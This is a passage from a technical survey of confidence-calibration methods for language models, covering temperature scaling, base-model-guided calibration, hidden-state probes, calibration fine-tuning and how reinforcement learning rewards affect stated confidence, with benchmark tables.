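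The argument has a few exceptions. Platt scaling with a negative $a$ reverses the ranking. Separate maps for different subjects can change whether a history answer ranks above a mathematics answer. Isotonic regression never reverses a pair, but its steps turn some ordered pairs into ties, as *Beyond ECE* points out. These ties can raise AUROC slightly if the original order was wrong, or lower it if the order was right. Histogram binning gives all scores within an interval the same value, so it loses more of the ranking. In *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024), a version of it was the best method overall for calibration but lowered AUROC in most cases.

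Temperature scaling is also an exception when there are more than two options, because confidence then depends on all the logits. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) gives an example that logits of (1, 0, 0) and (3, 2.9, 0) reproduce:

| Logits | Confidence at $T=1$ | Confidence at $T=3$ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.576 | 0.411 |
| (3, 2.9, 0) | 0.512 | 0.428 |

At a temperature of 1, the first answer ranks higher. It has two moderately weak alternatives, and both gain probability as the temperature rises. The second answer has one alternative that is almost as likely and another that remains much less likely, so it loses less probability and eventually ranks higher than the first.

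Such reversals have little effect in practice. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) tested three image classifiers that could decline to answer when their confidence was low. Temperature scaling improved ECE but hardly brought the classifiers closer to an ideal ranking. Averaging five independently trained networks helped most, because it added new information about each image.

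### Borrowing calibration from the base model

A base model has learned to predict text but has not yet been post-trained to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Base models are often better calibrated than post-trained models, and reinforcement learning is one of several causes of the difference. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2 7B on TriviaQA at successive stages of post-training. The model's ECE rose from 0.163 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.196 after preference training and 0.212 after reinforcement learning. If the base model is still available, its confidence can replace the labels used to fit a correction.

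Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) use the base model's confidence to fit a temperature for the post-trained model in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*. Choosing the temperature that brings the two models' probabilities closest together across all the unlabelled multiple-choice questions makes the post-trained model underconfident, because the models sometimes choose different options. The base model's confidence then refers to an answer the post-trained model didn't give.

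Suppose the base model and the post-trained model disagree on 20% of the questions, and on those questions the base model is right 30% of the time and the post-trained model 55%. Even if the base model is perfectly calibrated, copying its confidence makes the post-trained model's confidence 25 points too low on these questions, or 5 points too low overall.

Disagreements also distort the fit. Suppose the post-trained model has logits of (3, 0, 0, 0) and the base model gives the first option a probability of only 0.1. No temperature can make the first option less likely than the others, so the best fit is an infinite temperature, which gives each option 0.25. Luo and colleagues state that this happens whenever the base model gives the chosen option less than $1/K$, which is true for two options but not always for more. With logits of (3, 2.9, 0) and base probabilities of (0.30, 0.65, 0.05),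 the best temperature is about 1.4. Still, enough questions like the first example will push the fitted temperature too high.

Their method, Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment or DACA, simply leaves out the questions on which the models disagree:

$$\min_{T>0} \; \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}\bigl[\hat{y}_{\text{base}}(x) = \hat{y}_{\text{post}}(x)\bigr]\; \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_{\text{base}}(x)\,\|\,p_{\text{post},T}(x)\bigr)$$

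Here $\hat{y}$ is the option a model chooses, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The fitted temperature then applies to every question, including those with disagreement. Those questions are probably harder on average, so the correction may be too weak for them.

Averaged over the 57 subjects of MMLU, the ECEs were:

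| Model | Uncorrected | DACA | Temperature fitted to labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.164 | 0.084 | 0.087 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.237 | 0.086 | 0.097 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.162 | 0.095 | 0.086 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.129 | 0.078 | 0.084 |

DACA did about as well as fitting to labels, but the labelled method had only a small validation set for each subject. Some of the remaining calibration error is probably noise, because with ten bins and roughly 250 test questions per subject, even a perfectly calibrated estimator would have an ECE of around 0.05.

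The base model can come from a different developer. Luo and colleagues reduced GPT-4o's ECE on the medical exam questions of MedMCQA from 0.212 to 0.070 with the base version of Gemma 3 12B, and to 0.080 with the base version of Llama 3 8B. Gemma was the better calibrated of the two on these questions, so the quality of the base model seems to matter.

DACA needs a fixed set of options. BaseCal, the method of Tan and colleagues, works on free text. Its simpler version, re-evaluation, feeds the question $x$ and the finished answer $s$ to the base model and averages the probabilities that the base model assigns to the answer's $n$ tokens:

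$$c_{\text{base}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_{\text{base}}(s_i \mid x, s_{<i})$$

This fits no parameters at all, but every answer requires a run of a second model of the same size. The other version avoids that run by training a linear projection from the post-trained model's final hidden state $h^{\text{post}}$ to the base model's state $h^{\text{base}}$ for the same text:

$$\min_{W,\,b} \; \sum \bigl\| W h^{\text{post}} + b - h^{\text{base}} \bigr\|^2$$

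At run time, the base model's output layer turns the projected state into token probabilities, which the estimator averages as before. The post-trained model still writes its answers from its unprojected states. Training the projection requires questions and generated answers, but nobody has to grade the answers.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the ECEs were:

| Estimator | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | SQuAD | MMLU |
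|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own token probabilities | 0.173 | 0.453 | 0.383 | 0.526 | 0.107 |
| BaseCal, projection | 0.039 | 0.249 | 0.209 | 0.313 | 0.034 |
| BaseCal, re-evaluation | 0.031 | 0.246 | 0.187 | 0.296 | 0.038 |
| Temperature fitted to labels | 0.023 | 0.046 | 0.093 | 0.091 | 0.031 |

Averaged over three models and the five datasets, re-evaluation cut ECE by 56% and projection cut it by 50%. On MMLU, re-evaluation also had a lower ECE than DACA for all three models. But an ECE of 0.25 or 0.30 is still poor, and on three of the four free-text datasets, using labels lowered ECE far more than using a base model. The labelled baseline did badly for Qwen2.5 7B on MMLU, though, with an ECE of 0.226 against 0.070 for DACA. Since both methods fit just one temperature, the labelled version probably started from different scores or was fitted badly.

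BaseCal's projection transfers to new datasets better than labelled temperature scaling does. When Tan and colleagues trained the projection on one free-text dataset and tested it on another, its average ECE was the same as when they trained and tested on the same dataset, while the ECE of labelled temperature scaling rose by 0.089. A temperature fitted on questions the model usually gets right will be too low for questions it usually gets wrong. The projection's stability is less impressive on Natural Questions and SQuAD, where its calibration was poor even without a change of dataset.

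Both papers also report higher accuracy among answers whose confidence exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 0.9. This is little evidence of better ranking, because lowering every confidence leaves only the answers that already ranked highest above the threshold.

### Probes before and after the answer

A final hidden state in an 8-billion-parameter model typically has about 4,000 numbers. Two answers with the same token probability can have very different hidden states, so a probe can separate answers to which a recalibration map must assign the same confidence. A probe can therefore improve AUROC as well as ECE.

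P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", estimates the probability that a model will answer a question correctly, before the model writes anything. Kadavath and colleagues introduced the idea in 2022. In the version that Khanmohammadi and colleagues describe, a small classifier predicts this from the model's hidden state at the end of the question, after training on labels that record whether the model's answers were correct. A system can use the estimate to pass a hard question to a stronger model without first generating an answer. However, the classifier's input doesn't include the answer, so two different answers to the same question, such as "Melbourne" and "Canberra", would get the same confidence.

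SAPLMA, which Azaria and Mitchell published in 2023, takes the hidden state at the last token of a complete statement and predicts whether the statement is true. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), the probe is a network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. It has about 1.1 million weights when the hidden state contains 4,096 numbers. Azaria and Mitchell trained it for five epochs on true and false statements about five topics and tested it on a sixth, so that it could not succeed by learning topic-specific facts.

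SAPLMA leaves the language model unchanged, but it is a trained classifier and needs labelled statements. It also needs tuning, because the choice of layer is a hyperparameter. Azaria and Mitchell compared probes on five layers, though they did not tune the training settings. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tries six layers and reports the best one for each model, which may make the probe look slightly better than it would on fresh data. *LUMOS* (2026) chooses the layer by AUROC on a separate development set, which is safer but requires more labels.

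### CCPS: how easily can a push change the answer?

Khanmohammadi and colleagues' own method, CCPS, measures how firmly a hidden state supports the token that the model chose. Its name stands for calibrating LLM confidence by probing perturbed representation stability. The procedure starts with the final hidden state $H_0$ that produced a token $t$ of the answer, and looks for the direction in which the probability of $t$ falls fastest. That is the gradient of the token's logarithmic penalty, scaled to length 1:

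$$d = \frac{\nabla_{H_0}\bigl[-\log p(t \mid H_0)\bigr]}{\bigl\|\nabla_{H_0}\bigl[-\log p(t \mid H_0)\bigr]\bigr\|}$$

If the output layer computes each logit as the dot product of a weight vector $w_j$ and the hidden state, the gradient is $\sum_j p_j w_j - w_t$. It points away from the chosen token's weight vector $w_t$ and towards the average of all the tokens' weight vectors, weighted by their probabilities $p_j$.

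CCPS then moves the state along this direction in five equal steps, up to a distance of 20:

$$H_s = H_0 + 4s\,d, \qquad s = 1, \dots, 5$$

After each step, the output layer computes new token probabilities. The rest of the model doesn't have to run again.

For illustration, suppose only two tokens matter and each step narrows the gap between their logits by 1. The chosen token's probability then changes as follows for a starting gap of 2.5 or 6:

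| Distance moved | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting gap of 2.5 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Starting gap of 6 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.73 |

The first answer changes at the third step, while the second stays the same through all five. In this simple case, the result depends only on the original gap. With a real vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, it also depends on which other tokens hold the remaining probability and how their weight vectors differ from the chosen token's.

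CCPS summarizes each token's behaviour in 75 features. Some describe the original state, including the entropy of the token probabilities and the margin between the top two tokens. Others record the length of the gradient before scaling, the distance at which the top token changes, and the mean, spread and extremes of the probabilities over the five steps. The rest measure how far the perturbed states and distributions are from the original ones.

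A small network turns the features into a confidence score. For multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter, the network has about 9,500 weights. For longer answers, it combines the features of neighbouring tokens, then condenses the whole sequence to a fixed size. Training has two stages of 5,000 steps each. The first separates the features of correct and incorrect answers, and the second trains the network to predict correctness. Both stages require graded examples. Khanmohammadi and colleagues graded the multiple-choice answers by matching letters and the free-text answers with GPT-4o mini.

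In the trained networks, high entropy in the original state lowered confidence, while a wide margin after the perturbation and a large distance before the top token changed both raised it. All these features are calculated from the final hidden state, the chosen token and the fixed output layer, so a large enough probe on the same states could in principle learn them. CCPS presumably helps because it condenses thousands of numbers into 75 that are already related to confidence, which makes the classifier easier to train on limited labels.

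CCPS also took a good deal of tuning. Khanmohammadi and colleagues searched over the number and size of the layers, the activation functions and other design choices, and they warn that the distance and number of steps may need retuning for other models or tasks. They kept the published architectures and training settings for the competing methods, including calibration-tuning, which usually had a higher ECE than CCPS in their tests. Some of CCPS's lead may therefore come from the extra search.

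## How does supervised fine-tuning teach a model its own error rate?

A probe can use only the information already in a frozen model's hidden states. Calibration-tuning changes the weights that produce those states, so the model can learn to compute more of the information that predicts its mistakes. Supervised calibration-tuning uses a fixed set of examples, each labeled only with whether one particular answer was right. The labels don't include how often the model is right on a certain kind of question, such as 70% of the time.

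The model can still learn its own error rate if the training penalty is a proper scoring rule. Suppose it gets seven of ten questions right and has no way to tell the ten apart. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.7 then produces the lowest average penalty. The penalty can fall further only if the model learns some difference between the seven questions it gets right and the three it gets wrong.

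### Grading, training and rescaling

Kapoor and colleagues developed a procedure for Llama 2 7B and 13B, Mistral 7B and the chat version of each. The model first answers questions from 16 public datasets with greedy decoding, producing about 20,000 examples. A program grades multiple-choice answers by comparing letters, and GPT-3.5 Turbo grades free-text answers by comparing them with a reference answer.

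The choice of grader affects how well the estimator is calibrated. On five MMLU subjects, Kapoor and colleagues compared the accuracy measured by each automatic grader with the accuracy measured by human graders. The average difference was 16.8 percentage points for searching the response for the reference answer, 8.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 4.5 for GPT-4. They chose GPT-3.5 Turbo because it was fast and cheap. An estimator trained on a grader's labels learns how often that grader accepts an answer, so a grader that is 9 points too lenient makes the estimator about 9 points overconfident, and a test that uses the same grader won't reveal this.

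The next step trains a LoRA adapter on a prompt that contains the question $x$, the model's answer $s$ and a request to judge the answer, with "i" for incorrect and "ii" for correct. If $t_y$ is the right reply for an answer with label $y$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log q_\theta(t_y \mid x, s) \;+\; \kappa\,\mathrm{JSD}\bigl(p_{\theta_0}\,\|\,q_\theta\bigr)$$

The first term is the logarithmic score. The second, weighted by $\kappa$, penalizes divergence of the tuned model's token probabilities $q_\theta$ from the original model's probabilities $p_{\theta_0}$. After training, the confidence is P(True), computed with the tuned weights, with "i" replacing "False" and "ii" replacing "True".

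Kapoor and colleagues use an adapter with rank 8, a scaling factor of 32 and a dropout rate of 0.1, which they describe as default values. They train for 10,000 steps of 32 examples at a peak learning rate of 0.0001, then fit a temperature on 2,000 held-out examples.

A small network trained on the model's frozen final-layer states beat simple baselines on multiple-choice questions. Training an adapter underneath the same network changes the features it receives, which was necessary for free-text answers. The adapter combined with the judging prompt worked best.

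### Why the penalty matters

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) compares each of two distributions with their average. It equals the disagreement $D$ between two passes of Monte Carlo dropout, and it never exceeds 0.69. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence has no upper limit. In one direction, it becomes infinite if the tuned model gives zero probability to a token that the original model might have used. In the other, it lets the tuned model concentrate on one of several plausible continuations and drop the rest. Kapoor and colleagues tried both directions and chose JSD because it gave better results, although their ablation table labels the penalty "KL".

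Averaged over the six models, the ablation gave these results:

| | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Without the penalty | 29.9% | 70.2% |
| With the penalty | 10.8% | 71.6% |

The penalty cut ECE by almost two thirds but hardly changed the ranking. A likely reason is that training repeats the same examples. At 32 examples per step, 10,000 steps amount to at least 16 passes through the data, enough for a model to memorize many of the labels. The logarithmic score then rewards confidences near 0 and 1 on the training examples, and the model gives equally extreme confidences on new ones. The penalty limits this effect by keeping the model's predictions close to those of the original model. If the figures come from before the temperature step, that step might have reduced the difference in ECE.

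Kapoor and colleagues also varied the number of graded examples, down to 200. On free-text questions, it took about 1,000 examples to beat the baselines, and these worked almost as well as 20,000. More data kept improving calibration and discrimination, but the gains shrank after about 5,000 examples.

### What does the adapter learn?

An adapter could predict errors by checking whether the answer fits the question, or it could ignore the answer and learn which topics the model tends to get wrong. Kapoor and colleagues compare the second method to judging how well a friend speaks foreign languages from a spreadsheet of past mistakes, which requires recognizing the language but not understanding it.

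One experiment tested whether fine-tuning teaches a model which questions it gets right or which answers are right. It replaced the answers in the training data with incorrect options but kept the labels of the original answers. If the model had correctly answered "Melbourne", the example might now pair "Sydney" with the label "correct". The labels still show which questions the model gets right, but they are no longer useful for learning which answers are right.

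The adapter trained on swapped answers did about as well as a probe trained on the real answers, but much worse than an adapter trained on the real answers. So calibration-tuning learns a good deal about how difficult questions are, but the best results also depend on the answer. What it learns isn't especially specific to the model either, since a tuned Mistral 7B ranked Llama 2 7B's answers better than a tuned Llama 2 7B did.

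The distinction matters in practice. Like P(IK), an estimator that recognizes only hard questions can't choose between two answers to the same question.

### ConfTuner: a Brier score for written numbers

Kapoor and colleagues read the confidence from the probabilities of two tokens, which many commercial services hide. Training a model to write its confidence as text, such as "70%", takes more care. If the training text has "100%" after every correct answer and "0%" after every wrong one, and the model is right 70% of the time, ordinary language-model training would teach it to write "100%" with probability 0.7 and "0%" with probability 0.3. With greedy decoding, it would always write "100%".

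Earlier methods therefore constructed target percentages. SaySelf, for example, samples 100 responses per question to estimate how consistent the model is. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, changed the loss instead. Their method takes the model's logits for the tokens 0 to $N$ at the point where it writes its confidence, and converts them into probabilities $q_0, \dots, q_N$. The tokenized Brier score is the expected squared error of the number the model would write:

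$$\ell = \sum_{i=0}^{N} \left(\frac{i}{N} - y\right)^2 q_i$$

The only label is $y$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true probability of a correct answer is $\eta$, the average loss is

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell] = \eta(1-\eta) + \sum_{i=0}^{N} q_i\left(\frac{i}{N} - \eta\right)^2$$

The first term is fixed. The second is a weighted average of squared distances, so it is smallest when all the probability is on the token nearest to $\eta$. For $\eta = 0.7$, the average losses are:

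| What the model writes | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Always "70%" | 0.21 |
| "50%" or "90%", equally often | 0.25 |
| Always "100%" | 0.30 |
| "100%" with probability 0.7, otherwise "0%" | 0.42 |

The second and fourth rows also average 70% confidence, but a user sees only one number, and the loss penalizes the randomness.

The proof describes the best possible outcome, and training doesn't always get close to it. Li and colleagues trained rank-8 adapters on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, and found that 2,000 examples were enough. ECE on new HotpotQA questions fell from 0.480 to 0.041 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.677 to 0.103 for Ministral 8B, but only from 0.631 to 0.421 for Qwen2.5 7B. One possible reason is that the loss changes the logit of token $i$ in proportion to $q_i$. If a model puts 99% of its probability on one high number, each update barely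 changes the logits of the other numbers, even when the answer is wrong.

Li and colleagues added the ordinary language-modelling loss as a second term when tuning Llama, because without it the tuned model sometimes left out its confidence or repeated itself. The added term lowered Llama's ECE from 0.072 to 0.041 but raised Ministral's from 0.103 to 0.180, and they left it out for Ministral and Qwen. A penalty that ties the tuned model to its original behaviour evidently does not always help as much as it did for Kapoor and colleagues.

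ConfTuner also works better when the confidence estimate comes after the answer. When the Llama version generated its confidence before the answer, its average ECE over five datasets rose from 0.108 to 0.177 and its AUROC fell from 0.674 to 0.643. This fits the result with swapped answers, because confidence based on the question alone was useful but weaker.

### Does changing the weights help?

Li and colleagues tested this directly by replacing the adapter with a linear layer on the frozen model's final hidden state. The layer had the same shape as the model's own output layer. It started either from random weights or from the weights of the model's token embeddings, which the output layer shares in their setup. Averages over the five datasets were:

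| Trained part | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter (ConfTuner) | 0.108 | 0.674 |
| Linear layer, starting from the model's weights | 0.131 | 0.656 |
| Linear layer, random start | 0.200 | 0.634 |

A better starting point closed three quarters of the ECE gap between the randomly initialized layer and ConfTuner, though changing the features also helped. Someone who tried only the random start would have greatly overestimated the benefit of changing the model's weights.

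The final layer may also be a poor place for a probe. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) tested probes at various depths in five open-weight models. The probes predicted correctness best in intermediate layers, typically around layers 16 to 24, and calibration often got worse near the output. Kapoor and colleagues also used the final layer for their probe. Both comparisons show that an adapter beats a final-layer probe, which is weaker evidence for adapters than beating a probe on the best layer would be.

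### Calibration after preference training

Preference training teaches a model to favour the responses that people prefer, but it tends to exaggerate those preferences. If 70% of people prefer one response to another, the trained model may give the preferred response far more than 70% of their combined probability. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* that this exaggeration carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not that answer is correct.

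The proposed remedy, calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT), is ordinary training on the correct answer letters for 3,000 multiple-choice questions. Unlike the methods above, it needs no record of the model's own mistakes. Its loss is the logarithmic score for the correct option, so the training already rewards calibrated option probabilities.

A second version, regularized CFT (RCFT), aims for higher accuracy. It also trains the model to predict the text of the questions, and it adds a penalty for miscalibration. In each epoch, it sorts the training questions into bins by the model's highest option probability, computes the accuracy in each bin, and pulls the probability of the chosen option towards that accuracy.

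On 2,000 new questions from the same three datasets, the results were:

| Model | ECE before | ECE, temperature | ECE, CFT | ECE, RCFT | Accuracy before | Accuracy, CFT | Accuracy, RCFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.090 | 62% | 64% | 83% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.047 | 43% | 45% | 60% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.099 | 62% | 66% | 85% |
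| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.098 | 63% | 65% | 83% |

CFT had the lowest ECE for all four models and slightly raised accuracy. RCFT raised accuracy by 17 to 23 points, but its ECE was always higher than CFT's and, for two models, higher than with temperature scaling alone. The extra accuracy seems specific to the training datasets, because the two versions' accuracy differed by at most 1.4 points on the science questions of ARC-Challenge.

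Xiao and colleagues explain the trade-off with two regimes. Let $a^*$ be the highest accuracy that a model can reach while its ECE is exactly zero. They show that for any accuracy $a$, some model has a calibration error of at most

$$2\,|a^* - a|$$

$a^*$ is the highest accuracy a model can have without calibration error. In the calibratable regime, below $a^*$, training can in principle remove all of this error without lowering accuracy. Some error must remain in the non-calibratable regime, above $a^*$, so if $a^*$ is 60%, a model with 70% accuracy can't be perfectly calibrated. Xiao and colleagues place preference-trained models in the calibratable regime and models with heavy further training in the non-calibratable regime.

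The theory doesn't give the threshold for a real model, and the term "non-calibratable" overstates the limit. An RCFT model that answers 83% of questions correctly could give every answer a confidence of 0.83, which would bring ECE to about zero on similar questions without changing any answers. The limit can therefore apply only to the option probabilities that a particular kind of training produces.

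Memorization is a simpler explanation for RCFT's higher ECE. RCFT sets its calibration targets from the model's accuracy on the training questions, which rises as the model learns their answers. The targets then become too high for new questions.

An ablation shows why RCFT needs both parts of its loss. The model reached 90% accuracy when trained with the accuracy term alone, but it was poorly calibrated. Training with only the calibration term reduced ECE almost to zero, but accuracy fell to 25%, which is chance level for four options.

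### Training a model to state what a probe reads

Probes often predict correctness better than the model's own statements do, so they may be another source of training targets. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) offers an explanation. In Qwen2.5 7B, linear probes could predict both the model's accuracy and its stated confidence from the hidden states, but the directions for the two were nearly perpendicular. A model's hidden states can therefore contain a fairly good signal of its accuracy even when its stated confidence is largely unrelated to that signal.

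In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to state the probe's score as their confidence. In their method, Probe-SD, a reasoning model writes 20 responses to each TriviaQA question, each with a chain of thought, an answer and a confidence from 1 to 100. A linear probe computes a score from the hidden state just before the answer, and a program replaces the stated confidence, and any confidence mentioned in the reasoning, with that score. In one example, the model named York as the first British European City of Culture, with a confidence of 85, when the correct answer is Glasgow. The probe's score was 0.665, so the program changed the confidence to 66 and kept the wrong answer.

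A second language model then rejects responses whose wording no longer matches the number, such as "definitely" next to a 35. Xi and colleagues fine-tune the base version of the model on 10,000 of the remaining responses. The fine-tuned model needs no probe and can state its confidence through a text-only interface.

For Qwen3 14B, they compared several training targets. The last three columns are averages over three other sets of factual questions:

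| Training target | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets | Brier, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.715 | 0.468 |
| Share of the 20 answers that were correct | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.747 | 0.220 |
| Correctness labels, with ConfTuner's loss | 0.048 | 0.125 | 0.815 | 0.136 |
| Probe score of each response | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.783 | 0.147 |
| Average probe score of each question | 0.012 | 0.099 | 0.785 | 0.141 |

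Training on the same kind of responses without replacing the numbers left ECE on the other sets at 0.522, so the improvement comes from the new targets. The probe itself had an average ECE of 0.056 on those sets, so training loses some of its information. ConfTuner, which Xi and colleagues ran only once, had a better AUROC and Brier score than Probe-SD on those sets, an advantage that ECE alone doesn't show. However, among responses that also mentioned a confidence during the reasoning, ConfTuner's final number differed from it by more than 20 points in 28% of cases, compared with 0.1% for Probe-SD.

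The share of correct answers is a more accurate label than the probe score, but training on it produces a worse model. Xi and colleagues investigated this with two mixed sets of labels. Labels with the probe's ranking and the measured shares' values gave an ECE of 0.145 on the other datasets. Labels with the measured shares' ranking and the probe's values gave 0.233, no better than the measured shares alone. Their explanation is that the probe's ranking depends only on information in the hidden states, which the tuned model can learn to use. The measured shares also vary for reasons that the hidden states don't reflect, and the model can only memorize that variation question by question, which doesn't help it with new questions.

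The average score for a question worked better than a separate score for each response, which again suggests that these methods mainly learn question difficulty. When a question had both right and wrong responses, the probe ranked them with an AUROC of only 0.65. Neither the probe nor the tuned model could detect firm misconceptions. When the model gave the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question in every order of the options, the probe's average confidence was still 0.67.

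*Making LLMs Say What They Know* (2026) trained LoRA adapters for eight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, using probe scores as targets. For models of up to 32 billion parameters, the written confidence recovered 91% to 115% of the probe's discrimination. At 70 billion, a two-stage version closed 66% of the gap, but only when the confidence came from token probabilities rather than the written number.

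Kale also trains one predictor to imitate another, but leaves the language model unchanged. One probe reads the hidden state after the answer, and its outputs become the training targets for a second probe that reads the hidden state before the answer. The second probe can predict an error before the model starts writing, but the model's own statements stay as poorly calibrated as before.

### A switchable adapter or a single model?

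Kapoor and colleagues use the original model to write each answer and turn on an adapter only to judge it. Training the adapter therefore can't change the answers or their accuracy, and the graded examples still describe the model that users will see.

IBM's Granite models have used the same arrangement. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* describes an uncertainty adapter for Granite 3.2 8B that gives one of ten certainty percentages when asked and otherwise leaves the model's abilities intact. The adapter learns to imitate a separately trained calibrator. The main drawback of an ordinary adapter is that it has to process the question and answer again with its own weights. *Activated LoRA* (2025) describes an adapter that can reuse the values the base model has already computed, and it predicted certainty scores about as accurately as an ordinary adapter.

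Using a single set of weights is simpler to deploy because the model gives its answer and confidence in one response. But the training can change the answers. Llama 3.1 8B became less accurate on all five datasets after ConfTuner training, by 2.3 points on average. On StrategyQA, whose questions require several unstated steps of reasoning, all three of Li and colleagues' models lost 3 to 6 points.

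Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, reports a larger decline for Gemma 3 4B. He sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 questions, converted the number of correct ones into a percentage and trained the model to state it after its most frequent answer. His preregistered plan kept only questions whose most frequent answer was correct, which left 1,107 examples, nearly all with high confidence. The trained model stated high confidence on almost every question, and its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509.

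Adding back the other questions raised AUROC to 0.774, so the model needed examples of low confidence to learn when to express it. Even then, it almost always wrote "5%" or "95%". Answers marked 5% were right 22% of the time and those marked 95% were right 77%, which implies an ECE of about 0.18. Accuracy fell from 57% to 50% with both versions of the training data. Wrong answers can't be the main cause, because the filtered version contained none.

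Probe-SD appears to avoid this loss of accuracy. Qwen3 14B's accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 72.9% to 74.9%, which Xi and colleagues attribute to starting from the base model. When they started from the reasoning model, accuracy stayed at 72.9% for Qwen and fell from 66.4% to 64.4% for Ministral 3 8B.

The switchable adapter is the safer choice for anyone who can run the model's weights, because a mistake in the calibration training can't damage the answers. A single model makes more sense when users see only text, provided that someone measures its accuracy again after training. However, Kapoor and colleagues point out that the correctness labels go out of date as the model's answers change during training. Keeping the labels current requires sampling and grading new answers throughout training, so a fixed set of examples isn't enough.

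## How does reinforcement learning train answers and confidence together?

Reinforcement learning avoids outdated labels by grading new answers throughout training. At each step, the model writes several responses to a question, a program computes a reward for each one, and an update makes the responses with higher rewards more likely. Developers already train reasoning models this way on mathematics and code, but they usually reward only correctness, which tends to make a model overconfident.

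### Why rewarding only correct answers causes overconfidence

Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. An answer that is right with probability $p$ then has an expected reward of $p$, whatever confidence the model states, so the reward doesn't penalize a model for always claiming 100%. It also favors guessing over declining to answer, because "I don't know" earns 0 and a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average.

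The effect on token probabilities is more direct. Take a group of yes-or-no questions that the model can't tell apart, where "yes" is right 60% of the time. If the model answers "yes" with probability $\pi$, its expected reward is

$$0.6\pi + 0.4(1-\pi) = 0.4 + 0.2\pi$$

This is highest at $\pi = 1$, so training pushes the token probability to 1. Supervised training on the same questions would bring it to 0.6, because the logarithmic score is strictly proper.

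In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions with a correctness-only reward. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, but the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50 and an ECE of 0.37, the same scores it would get by stating 100% every time. The ECE was 0.53 before training and fell only because accuracy rose.

### Supervised repair after reinforcement learning

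*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) compares three ways of fine-tuning Qwen3 4B on the same data from seven benchmarks: supervised fine-tuning, group relative policy optimization (GRPO) and direct preference optimization (DPO). GRPO samples a group of responses to each question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. DPO trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The paper discusses proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older relative of GRPO, only in theory.

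For classification tasks, the confidence was the probability of the chosen label, rescaled so that the probabilities of all the labels add up to 1. For the other tasks, it was a version of P(True) with "Yes" and "No" as the replies. The averages over the seven benchmarks were:

| | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
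| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

GRPO and DPO both lowered ECE, and only DPO lowered AUROC, although the paper's abstract describes both methods as degrading confidence. Most of GRPO's improvement in ECE probably reflects its higher accuracy. The original model had already gone through reinforcement learning, so the experiment shows how well each method repairs an overconfident model, not how much reinforcement learning harms a well-calibrated one.

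The reward explains much of the difference. Xie and colleagues included yes-or-no judgments in the GRPO training and gave a reward of 1 for each correct judgment. The best policy under this reward is to say "Yes" with certainty whenever the answer is more likely right than wrong, and "No" otherwise. The GRPO model came close to this on TriviaQA. Its average confidence was 0.01 in a group of answers with 44% accuracy and 0.96 in the next group, with 67% accuracy. The supervised model's average confidence was 0.46 in a group with 44% accuracy and 0.64 in one with 64%.

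The supervised repair depends on training the model on its own responses. For GSM8K and TriviaQA, Xie and colleagues sampled responses from the original model, kept correct ones as training text, and added incorrect ones for the yes-or-no judgments. GSM8K accuracy rose from 92.5% to 94.6% with these responses, but fell to 83.1% with the dataset's own solutions, which were written in a different style. TriviaQA accuracy fell from 54.2% to 52.5%.

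The repaired model's lookups are easier to control. In one test, a system looked up documents for a TriviaQA question whenever the model's confidence was below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered a lookup from 25% to 31% with the original model, but from 2% to 84% with the repaired one. At a threshold of 0.7, the repaired model looked up documents for 58% of the questions and got 95% of the accuracy gain from doing so for every question. All of these tests used benchmarks that had also supplied training data, so the repair may work less well on other tasks.

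### Trading classification accuracy for calibration

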